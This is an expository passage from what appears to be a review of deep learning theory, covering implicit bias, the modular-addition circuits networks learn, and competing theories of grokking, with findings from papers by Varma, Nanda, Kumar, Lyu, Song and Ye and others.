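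The formula also predicts a learning order when the encoding makes every representation equally strong. Suppose a network must combine several shuffles of three cards, and each of the six possible shuffles has its own input, adjusted to have an average of zero. One representation, of dimension 1, records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, of dimension 2, contains the remaining information. The formula predicts that the network learns the even-odd distinction first, by a factor of 1.4 for two shuffles and 16 for nine. Between the two drops in the loss, the network would give equal scores to the three arrangements with the right parity. The formula therefore predicts which errors a half-trained network makes, which an average error rate could not show.

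Marchetti and colleagues also found that two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For addition modulo 71, their construction takes 210 neurons to add two numbers and 197,120 to add ten. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, can add any number of them with a fixed width. They built that solution by hand, and although some of their trained recurrent networks had a similar structure, they have not proved that gradient descent finds it.

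Kunin and colleagues' theory assumes squared-error loss, vanishingly small starting weights, polynomial activations and training on every possible sequence. They also assume, based on experiments, that newly active neurons keep the representation they aligned with. They have proved only for a much simpler class of linear networks that their step-by-step account matches gradient descent in the limit.

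### Preferences that no norm describes

Margin theorems raise the hope of a general rule: of all the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, training picks the one with the lowest value of some quantity R, such as a norm. Razin and Cohen argued against this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. A small table shows how such a rule can fail.

A two-by-two table with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0) has one missing entry, which can be filled in by training a product of square matrices on the three known entries. The table's determinant, the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, is −1 whatever the missing entry is. With very small steps and suitably balanced starting matrices, gradient descent cannot change the sign of the learned table's determinant. If that sign starts out positive, the product of the diagonal entries must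 stay above about 1 once training has nearly fitted the two known 1s. When the entry that should be 0 has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must therefore exceed about 100, and it grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

Every norm of the table then grows without limit too, although filling the gap with 0 would have fit the data perfectly with a small norm. As the norms grow, the table gets ever closer to rank one. So the preference for low rank that Arora and his co-authors saw in their experiments can persist where a preference for small norms fails.

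Vardi and Shamir proved that for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared loss, no function of the weights exactly describes which solution gradient descent reaches, though an approximate description is possible. Vardi later surveyed the subject in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022).

These results rule out a theory that finds the solution by minimizing R and ignores the path that training took. They don't make the outcome unpredictable, since the sign of the starting determinant predicts it in the table example. They also don't contradict the margin theorems, which concern classification losses that never reach zero.

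Waves in the weights of a network trained on modular addition don't show which algorithm it uses, because networks can combine the waves in different ways. Zhong and colleagues found two such algorithms in trained networks and named them the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the two angles, as described above. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the sum in either case. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint falls close to the centre and gives only a weak signal, so the network needs other frequencies to handle those pairs.

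### Whether the question or the mathematics is missing

Theorists have been asking which solution training prefers since at least 2014, so the usual complaint that deep learning theory asks the wrong question doesn't fit this line of work. For linear classifiers, they have an exact answer that covers unfamiliar inputs. For modular addition, the answer covers the features the network learns and, under stronger assumptions, the order in which those features appear. Neither answer required a wholly new kind of mathematics. Soudry and colleagues used standard optimization theory, and Morwani and colleagues combined it with two-century-old Fourier analysis.

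Much of the difficulty with larger networks is mathematical. Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep networks but doesn't determine which of the many points satisfying the KKT conditions training will reach. The theory of the order in which networks learn features has not yet been extended to deep or recurrent networks.

But better mathematics would not be enough, because both successes also relied on complete knowledge of the data. Step 4 of the modular addition proof works because every pair of numbers plays the same role, and the waves come from that symmetry. Nobody has a comparable description of English text or of the scenes in a video game. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can inspect every training example but have not found a simple description of the distributions behind the examples.

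Explaining why the agents ran past the coin requires both kinds of progress. A theorist using a margin argument would have to compare "reach the coin" with "run to the right" by the margin each allows for a given size of weights. In the example with two training points, this comparison took one line because the features were given, and doubling one of them changed the answer. In CoinRun, the agent's network learns its features from pixels during training, so a theorist would have to predict those features before comparing the two solutions.

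## Grokking explained by which solution is cheaper

A network trained on part of an addition table can memorize the entries it has seen or learn the rule, but only the rule gives the right answers for the rest of the table. Some networks memorize first and learn the rule later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for operations such as modular division and the composition of permutations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, as in the modular addition tasks described earlier.

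A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached almost perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed rise in test accuracy *grokking*.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one table of permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% makes it about six times as long. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

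### Progress before the jump

The network changes internally while test accuracy is flat. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network added by the wave method described in the last section, with five frequencies. The researchers then went back and measured two quantities at each stage of training.

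- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five final frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the wave method starts to work.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. It stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

These measures divided training into three phases.

1. *Memorization*, up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting the data without the waves.
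2. *Circuit formation*, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was giving the same answers to the training pairs by a different method.
3. *Cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The weights shrank sharply as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

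The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the network had built the wave method. Until the cleanup, the memorizing part was still adding wrong answers on unseen pairs.

Nobody could have calculated these two measures during that training run, because they require the frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. They found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization, which suggests that the penalty drove the change.

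### What a circuit costs

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this suggestion into a theory with testable predictions. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. In the theory, two families of circuits both fit the training data. Memorizing circuits store the examples one by one, and generalizing circuits compute the rule.

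The network gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, and training minimizes

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights and α the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as a correct network becomes more confident. With two possible answers and logits of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.31. Doubling both logits lowers it to 0.13, although the network's choice is the same. Larger logits generally need larger weights, however, and weight decay penalizes those. Training settles where the two pressures balance.

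A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces larger logits for the same weight norm. When two circuits fit the data equally well, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, so it doesn't reveal the switch.

A circuit that memorizes should need a larger squared norm to reach a given level of confidence as the number of examples grows, because it has to store each new one. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so the squared norm it needs should stay the same. The made-up squared norms below assume that memorization needs 2 units per hundred examples.

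| Training examples | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 30 | memorizing |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 | neither |
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 | generalizing |

The *critical dataset size* is the size at which the two penalties are equal, 1,500 in this table. The network should end up with the rule if the dataset is well above this size and stay with memorization if it is well below. Doubling the weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size doesn't change.

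The delay occurs only if the generalizing circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn, so that the network memorizes first. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only their strengths. The memorizing table needed twice as much norm but grew much faster at first. The simulation reproduced grokking, and the generalizing table didn't grow noticeably until about step 2,500. When the researchers made the generalizing table need more norm than the memorizing one, test loss never fell. When both tables grew at the same rate, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay.

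The circuit that needs less weight norm may not fully replace the other. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, where κ is roughly the number of layers. A circuit with norm P at strength 1 then has squared norm P²w^(2/κ) at strength w. For example, suppose P is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one, and their strengths g and m add up to 1.

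- *If κ = 1*, the total cost is g² + 4m². The minimum is at g = 0.8 and m = 0.2, so the network keeps some of its memorized answers.
- *If κ = 2*, the total cost is g + 4m. Any memorization is a waste, and the generalizing circuit takes over entirely.

Varma and colleagues proved this in general for circuits with identical outputs on the training data. Below κ = 2, every circuit keeps a share, and more efficient circuits keep larger ones. At κ = 2 and above, only the most efficient circuits remain.

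### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicted two behaviours that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. The first is *ungrokking*. If a network has found the rule and then trains further on fewer examples than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution and the network should lose the rule. This differs from ordinary forgetting, in which training on new examples typically overwrites old knowledge, because every remaining example still fits the rule.

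One-layer transformers were trained on the whole table for addition modulo 113 and then on small subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, an effect called ungrokking. The curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Nine other tasks, including other modular operations and permutations, showed ungrokking too, and in most of them the transition didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

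The researchers also directly tested the assumption about how large a norm each solution needs. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize. For networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and kept the runs in which waves accounted for more than 95% of the output. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the generalizing ones did not.

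The second prediction is *semi-grokking*. Near the critical size the circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might settle on a mixture and reach only middling test accuracy. The theory allows this but doesn't require it, since the network could also settle on one circuit, as the two values of κ show. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended in clear semi-grokking. Others paused partway, including one network with 1,532 examples that stayed near 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs before rising to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the runs that ended in semi-grokking would also have reached full accuracy with longer training, so the evidence for semi-grokking is much weaker than the evidence for ungrokking.

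Their experiments also showed that a single critical dataset size is too simple an explanation. Starting from random weights, one network reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the rule from the whole table still had about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000. So with 1,500 examples, what a network has learned by the end can depend on what it trained on before. In the small-dataset runs compared, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution.

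### Other tasks and other sizes

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed the competition between individual neurons. Each input to their network was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the numbers at three hidden positions. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons first fitted its 1,000 training examples using many of those neurons. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while most of the others shrank. When the researchers removed neurons in order, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, six or eight were enough to reproduce the whole network's predictions.

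A network with only four neurons can also compute the label, but it didn't appear in any of the five runs. This can fit a theory in which training ends at the solution with the lowest penalty, because weight decay penalizes the size of the weights, not the number of neurons. As in the last section, let a neuron's penalty be the size of its incoming weights (here including its bias) times the size of its outgoing weight. The four-neuron network that Merrill and colleagues describe has a total penalty of 9. An eight-neuron network, with one neuron for each setting of the three numbers, can give the same outputs with a total penalty of 8, because each neuron needs incoming weights of size 2 and an outgoing weight of only ½.

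The first solution is not always pure memorization either. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking was already above chance. That accuracy matched the share of test pairs, such as 5 + 9, whose reverse, 9 + 5, was in the training set, so the network had apparently already learned that order doesn't matter.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to networks of different sizes. On addition modulo 113, a network of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorize more random labels. These two trends lead to different outcomes for small, medium and large networks.

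A very small network can't memorize all its examples, so it has to learn some of the rule to lower its training loss. A medium-sized one can memorize them all, and if the dataset is below its critical size, the network doesn't go on to learn the rule. A large one memorizes and then groks. As network size increases, test accuracy can therefore rise, fall and rise again, a pattern known as *double descent*. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the dip deeper, and confirmed this by replacing a + b with (a + b)² in an experiment with 3,000 examples.

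Huang and colleagues also mixed the addition task with a second task that could only be memorized. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn to add, and below that size its test accuracy was near zero. The researchers suggest this could help explain why some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, since these models also have to store facts and learn rules at the same time. The differences between random seeds described earlier are another possible explanation, and both could contribute.

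This extension relies on measurement more than theory. Huang and colleagues observed that the critical size falls as networks grow, but didn't derive this from the efficiency of the circuits. They also inferred which circuit a network used from its test accuracy, without examining its internal workings.

### Sliding along the zero-loss line

Varma and colleagues treat the two circuits as ready-made parts that training strengthens or weakens. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) instead follows the weights themselves. Its simplest example is the two-weight model used earlier to explain convergence, in which any two weights that add up to 2 fit the only training example, 1 + 1 = 2.

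Musat starts the model at (−1, 1). Training quickly takes it to about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 0 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 8 for 3 + 4. Without weight decay it would stay there, because the difference between the weights would never change. With a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), that difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t. The model moves along the line of zero loss towards its point of smallest norm, (1, 1), which gives 7 for 3 + 4 and the correct sum for any other two numbers. Halving λ doubles the time this takes.

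He proved a general version for networks with smooth activations and squared loss. Close to the set of weights with zero loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to that set, so it keeps the weights near the set but doesn't push them along it. Weight decay moves the weights along the set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir independently derived a very similar two-stage description in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025).

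To check whether this movement could produce the wave method, Musat simulated a two-layer network on addition modulo 37, recalculating the second layer at every step to keep training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, while the first layer arranged the numbers in circles. The delay can therefore come entirely from the slow search for smaller weights, without an early period in which the network fits the data.

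These theorems apply when weight decay and the learning rate are vanishingly small. They don't cover cross-entropy, where the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound. The weights also start reducing their norm from wherever they first reach zero loss, so they may stop at a local minimum of the norm even when a solution with a smaller norm exists elsewhere.

The two-weight example also shows that the solution with the smallest norm need not be correct. Suppose the training example came from the rule "double the second number", which also gives 2 for the pair (1, 1). The weights (0, 2) would then be correct, and weight decay would move the model away from them to (1, 1). The training data, the path and the final weights would be the same as in the addition case, but test error would rise instead of falling. Weight decay helped with addition only because the weights for addition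 have the smallest norm of all those that fit the training example.

### Grokking while the weights grow

Another theory explains grokking mainly by the total size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports that training loss plotted against weight norm typically looks like an L, while test loss looks like a U. Large weights are enough to fit the training data, but only a middle range gives good predictions on new data. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits the training data quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk the weights to that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

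*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) gives this theory some support. In five networks of the same width but with different activations and regularization, the typical size of a weight at the moment of grokking was about 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

But networks can also grok while their weights grow. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run on division modulo 97 where test accuracy rose so late. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weight norm increased as it grokked. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for other networks on modular arithmetic. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which argues that the norm matters, cites similar results by Golechha on handwritten digits and film reviews.

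This evidence is a serious problem for the claim that the weights have to shrink. It is less of a problem for the efficiency account, which concerns the norm needed for a given level of confidence. The maximum-margin theorems showed that when a network is trained on cross-entropy without weight decay, its weights can keep growing while their direction moves towards larger margins relative to their norm. Varma and colleagues suggest that this implicit bias also favours the generalizing circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible. They acknowledge that their theory is incomplete without some additional effect of this kind.

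The reply doesn't cover every case, because Kumar and colleagues used squared loss. With that loss, larger outputs don't help once a network has fitted its examples. If its norm still rises while its training outputs stay close to their targets, the network ends with a solution that has a larger norm than the earlier one but produces nearly the same training outputs. Kumar and colleagues explain their result by a late switch from lazy to rich training, which concerns how fast features change, not the norm of the final solution.

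It's also unclear that norm is the right measure of a solution's complexity. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons or circuits. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose training is guided by error and some measure of complexity. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that grokking also occurs with penalties that favour sparse weights or low-rank matrices.

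The preferred solution can depend on the penalty. In the two-weight model, a penalty on |w₁| + |w₂| is the same at (0, 2), at (1, 1) and at every point between them. It would not push a model from (0, 2) toward (1, 1), so a model that reached (0, 2) would never learn to add. The claim that networks learn the solution with the lowest penalty is therefore not a prediction until someone specifies the penalty, and the right penalty depends on how the network is trained.

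### The right answers by another route

All these theories treat a jump in test accuracy as a sign that the network has found the generalizing solution. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports networks for which this is wrong. The networks, transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, had to combine two facts, such as working out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". During training they saw each of 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities on its own, but 2,000 of those facts did not appear in any question that combined two facts until the test.

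In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training questions by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to identify the linking entity (Michelle, in the example) in the test questions. The network didn't reliably use that entity to give the right answer until about a million steps. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each of the 2,000 facts in both the first and the second position, the same mechanism formed within 300,000 steps.

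They then added questions that used these facts only in the second position. Test accuracy again rose late, so the curve looked like grokking, but the correct answers didn't depend on finding the linking entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call such networks "fake grokked".

The difference affected the networks' answers when the researchers taught them 2,000 new facts. Networks with the intended mechanism could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question, but not as the second. The fake-grokked networks memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. The two kinds of network had learned different things despite comparable scores on the original test.

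The study covers one unusual architecture and only a few ways of adding data. The researchers also detected the linking entity by translating the middle layers' activity into entity names, which could miss an entity stored in another form. But the networks' behaviour on the new facts also supports their conclusion, and that evidence doesn't depend on this method.

### Choosing from a given list

The efficiency account predicts which of two solutions with perfect training accuracy will survive, which neither a generalization bound nor a convergence guarantee addresses. For modular addition, it made the surprising and correct prediction that a network would lose a rule it had learned when training examples were removed. The mathematics is simple, but the prediction depended on a new concept, the efficiency of a circuit, and a way to measure it.

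But for a new task, researchers would have to know the possible solutions before they could use the theory to predict which one a network learns. Varma and colleagues knew the generalizing method from Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a trained network, and they measured how large its weights had to be in networks that had already learned it. The theory also assumes that every circuit belongs to either the memorizing or the generalizing family. Varma and colleagues expect this assumption to fail in realistic networks, which combine many circuits that need weights of different sizes and are learned at different speeds. They don't explain why the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn or how the starting weights determine which version of it training finds.

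More data favoured the rule over memorization because it made memorization less efficient. This does not carry over to inner alignment problems such as CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "run to the right" both fit every ordinary training level and neither requires memorization. A million more such levels would leave the efficiency of both unchanged, so there is no critical dataset size at which the intended goal becomes more efficient. If running right is more efficient from the start, it will remain so after any amount of the same training.

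Different training data could change which solution is more efficient. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in 2% of the levels, running right no longer earned the reward on every level. An agent that kept running right would have needed to store exceptions, and more of them as the number of levels grew. With enough exceptions, the efficiency account would favour going for the coin, which fits what happened. This is only an analogy, because these agents learned from rewards and nobody measured how efficient either policy was. Researchers have since measured the efficiency of competing solutions in fine-tuned language models.

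## Grokking explained by which solution arrives first

A network can't switch to a more efficient solution until training has found it. The efficiency account assumes that the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn, but doesn't explain why. Other theories of grokking focus on that delay and on how quickly training can reach each solution from the starting weights. Some don't require any pressure towards small weights.

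### Features that change late

Kumar and colleagues argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network can fit its examples with whatever features it started with, and learn useful features only afterwards. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function, y = ½(β · x)², where x has D coordinates and β is a hidden direction. The network computes

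f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

where N is the number of neurons and wᵢ the weights of neuron i. A large α makes training lazy, as in the experiment with the student and teacher networks. A small ε makes every neuron almost linear, so the starting features are badly suited to a quadratic target.

A network needs roughly D² examples to learn this function if its features are fixed, but only roughly D if they can turn towards β. For D = 100, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. With a number of examples between these two, a lazy network first fits the training examples with the wrong features, and its test loss falls only once the features change. With too few examples it never generalizes, and with very many its test loss falls along with its training loss.

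Raising α lengthened the delay and lowering α removed it, all without weight decay. Changing only the labels could also control grokking. With the inputs fixed and the labels taken from different eigenvectors of the initial tangent kernel, the network generalized at once on the top eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because it pushes a network out of lazy training, not because it penalizes memorization. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 eliminated the delay before generalization, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. But this transformer stopped behaving like a lazy network early in training and still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues describe the lazy-to-rich switch as a sufficient but not necessary cause of grokking.

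### One run, two preferences

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a single training run can be biased toward one solution early and another late. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks whose initial output is zero, whose initial weights are multiplied by a large factor α, and which train with a small weight decay λ.

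1. *Early on*, the weights are so large that a slight change in their direction is enough to fit the data. The network behaves like a classifier with fixed features and finds the maximum-margin solution for those features.
2. *Weight decay then shrinks the weights*, whose size falls like αe^(−λt) over training time t. Their direction still barely changes.
3. *Around t = (ln α)/λ*, the weights are no longer large. Fitting the data now takes real changes in direction, and the network moves towards a large margin relative to its total weight norm.

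For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, the switch comes at about t = 4,600. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. As α grows, the switch becomes short compared with the wait before it, which would explain why test accuracy jumps. As in Lyu and Li's theorem, the late solution satisfies the KKT conditions but need not have the largest possible margin.

Neither the early preference nor the late one is correct in itself. Lyu and colleagues show this with a network that computes (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂, with a matching term for each further feature. Its predictions depend only on the effective weights w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂². Early training favors effective weights with a small sum of squares. Later training favors a small |w₁| + |w₂|, because that is the smallest value u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂² can take for given effective weights.

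The discussion of margins used two training points, (3, 1) with a positive label and (−3, −1) with a negative one. Early in training, the weights point along (3, 1). Late in training, they are proportional to (1, 0), because a unit of weight on the first feature adds three times as much margin as a unit on the second. For the new point (−1, 4), the early score is proportional to −3 + 4 = 1 and the late score to −1, so the predicted label changes from positive to negative.

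If the true rule uses only the first feature, this flip is grokking. If the true label is instead the sign of 3x₁ + x₂, the same training data and path take the network from the right answer to the wrong one. Lyu and colleagues produced both outcomes. With 256 examples of 100,000 coordinates each, only three of which affected the label, test accuracy jumped to 100% late in training. With 32 examples from a distribution that suited the network's early bias, test accuracy began at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call *misgrokking*.

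### Timing the two solutions

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers take to memorize and to generalize. Their main task was division modulo a prime p, and they trained each network on half of the division table. The generalization time is the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of the other half right. To measure the memorization time, they replaced the table with an equal number of random inputs with random labels, which a network can only memorize, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%. They planned ten seeds for each prime and model size, and averaged over the runs that reached the threshold.

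To compare models of different sizes, Song and Ye measured how much each could store, using a method from Morris and colleagues. Recording one of V equally likely labels takes log₂V bits. If a trained network gives the correct label probability q, recording that label with the network's help takes only −log₂q bits, and the difference is the amount the network has stored. Song and Ye trained each model on larger and larger sets of random labels and took the highest total number of bits stored as its capacity. Across six model sizes, capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter.

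For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 examples of about 6.85 bits each, or 43,300 bits in all. A model with about 55,000 parameters has just enough room for them. The *capacity fraction* f is the size of the dataset in bits divided by 0.785 times the number of parameters. The memorization times for all the datasets fell close to a single curve:

memorization time ≈ 12.068 · e^(11.109 f) epochs

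This gives about 111 epochs at f = 0.2 and about 1,027 at f = 0.4. For p = 113, these values of f correspond to models with about 276,000 and 138,000 parameters, so the model half the size takes about nine times as long to memorize the same data.

The generalization time also rises as models shrink, but less steeply than the memorization time, so many small models learned the rule before they could finish memorizing. They generalized with no delay even though they had room to store every training example, which capacity alone cannot explain. Larger models memorized faster and then grokked.

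Song and Ye looked for the smallest model that reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy in all ten seeds. The predicted size was the one at which the two times were equal. Over ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the predictions were systematically too large, typically by about 48%, and the error changed with the training settings, so each new setting needs its own correction.

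Some of the definitions favor the theory or make it less precise. A delay of one epoch counts as grokking. In 24 combinations of prime and model size that Song and Ye reran, the shortest delay among the seeds was never more than 16 epochs, whereas Power and colleagues waited hundreds of thousands of steps. Song and Ye also measured training accuracy with dropout active. When dropout was turned off for the measurement, memorization appeared two to fourteen times faster, which would move the crossing point. The generalization time and the observed delay come from the same test-accuracy curves, so some agreement between them is guaranteed.

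### A dataset too large to grok

Larger primes give a harder test, because Song and Ye fitted their formulas only up to p = 139. For this they fitted the memorization curve again over a different range, together with one for generalization:

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorize. A larger model helps only up to a point, because the memorization time can't fall below 2.94 epochs in this formula, while the generalization time keeps falling. At p ≈ 168 the two curves just touch, at about 1.8 million parameters and nine epochs. For larger primes they never meet, so no model of any size should consistently memorize first. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

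At p = 193, 197 and 199, no model size that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. But five models at 173, 181 and 191 did, even though these primes are above the predicted limit near 168. The ten-seed requirement also makes the disappearance look cleaner than it is, because a single seed without a delay disqualifies a model. One model at 197 had delays of one or two epochs in eight of its ten seeds. When Song and Ye measured the average times directly with five seeds, the curves still crossed at every prime they tested from 173 to 197. The formulas correctly predict that consistent grokking becomes rarer as the table grows, but they are wrong that it stops near 168.

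The theory also implies that grokking should be easier to find at p = 197 with less training data, because a smaller dataset is quicker to memorize. With five seeds per size, the smallest model that grokked had about 3.3 million parameters when trained on half the table, 760,000 when trained on 40% and 107,000 when trained on a quarter.

Lyu and colleagues' formula, (ln α)/λ, makes the delay inversely proportional to weight decay. In Song and Ye's transformers, however, doubling the weight decay cut the generalization time by only about 30%. In a simpler two-layer network, they found that the delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. When they added normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, the delay depended on weight decay about as weakly as the generalization time did in the transformers. The formula therefore seems to fit networks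 like those in Lyu and colleagues' theorem better than it fits transformers, although the two-layer experiments used only two or three seeds.

### Common solutions that training reaches slowly

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that the solutions networks reach slowly can still be the most common ones. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained networks on random labels) estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Settings that generalize filled a much larger volume than settings that only memorize, and no barrier of higher loss separated the two. A random choice among the weights that fit the data would therefore usually give a network that has learned the rule.

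The solution that training reaches is not random. Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute x² + y modulo 67 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Once the network had memorized its examples, its weights almost stopped moving. The distance they covered in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first hundred epochs, and towards 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. The remaining movement was nearly in a straight line. The researchers compare this to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast for its molecules to reach the arrangement they would otherwise settle into.

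They then swapped randomly chosen weights within each layer whenever the network's path became too straight, using a swap ratio of 1% and rejecting any swap that raised the loss too far. This substantially shortened the delay. Swapping two weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so the swaps cannot have worked by directly reducing the weight penalty. Large random noise had a similar effect. On this one small task, then, much of the delay came from how little the optimizer explored.

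This complicates the idea, discussed by Wilson, that networks generalize because simple solutions fill more of the space of weights. Networks may eventually learn the rule because it fills more of that space, but volume may still be a poor guide to what a network has learned when its developers stop training.

### One algorithm in different circuits

If the optimizer determines how fast a network reaches a solution, it might also determine which solution the network reaches. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31. All of them fitted the training data, but only some went on to generalize. Every network that generalized used the wave method, though the number of neurons carrying it varied.

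The researchers measured the effective number of neurons as (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. Four neurons of equal size count as 4, while four with sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6. With Adam, the first hidden layer of 256 neurons had an effective count of about 154. When the researchers rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, without changing its direction, the count rose to about 254. In the ordinary runs, weight decay had shrunk the neurons whose gradients were too small to offset it.

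The two circuits had training loss, average margin and weight norm within a few percent of each other, so these measures would hardly distinguish them in a finished network. Test accuracy was similar too, at 99.8% for the concentrated circuit and 97.6% for the spread-out one. But the concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons, while the spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

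This is evidence that the learning rule matters, but not that a network ends up with whichever circuit forms first. After a network had grokked, Sager and colleagues could still redistribute its circuit by changing the rule and continuing to train. In ordinary runs, the computation was spread over nearly all the neurons when the network first fitted its training data, and became concentrated during the delay before it generalized.

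### Whether grokking happens in practice

Nearly all this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that explaining grokking for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. Researchers see grokking mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and it becomes less extreme as the data grow. On images or text, they typically have to inflate the starting weights to produce it, and when the paper was written, attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. The same objection applies to the proof by Lyu and colleagues, because it requires very large starting weights.

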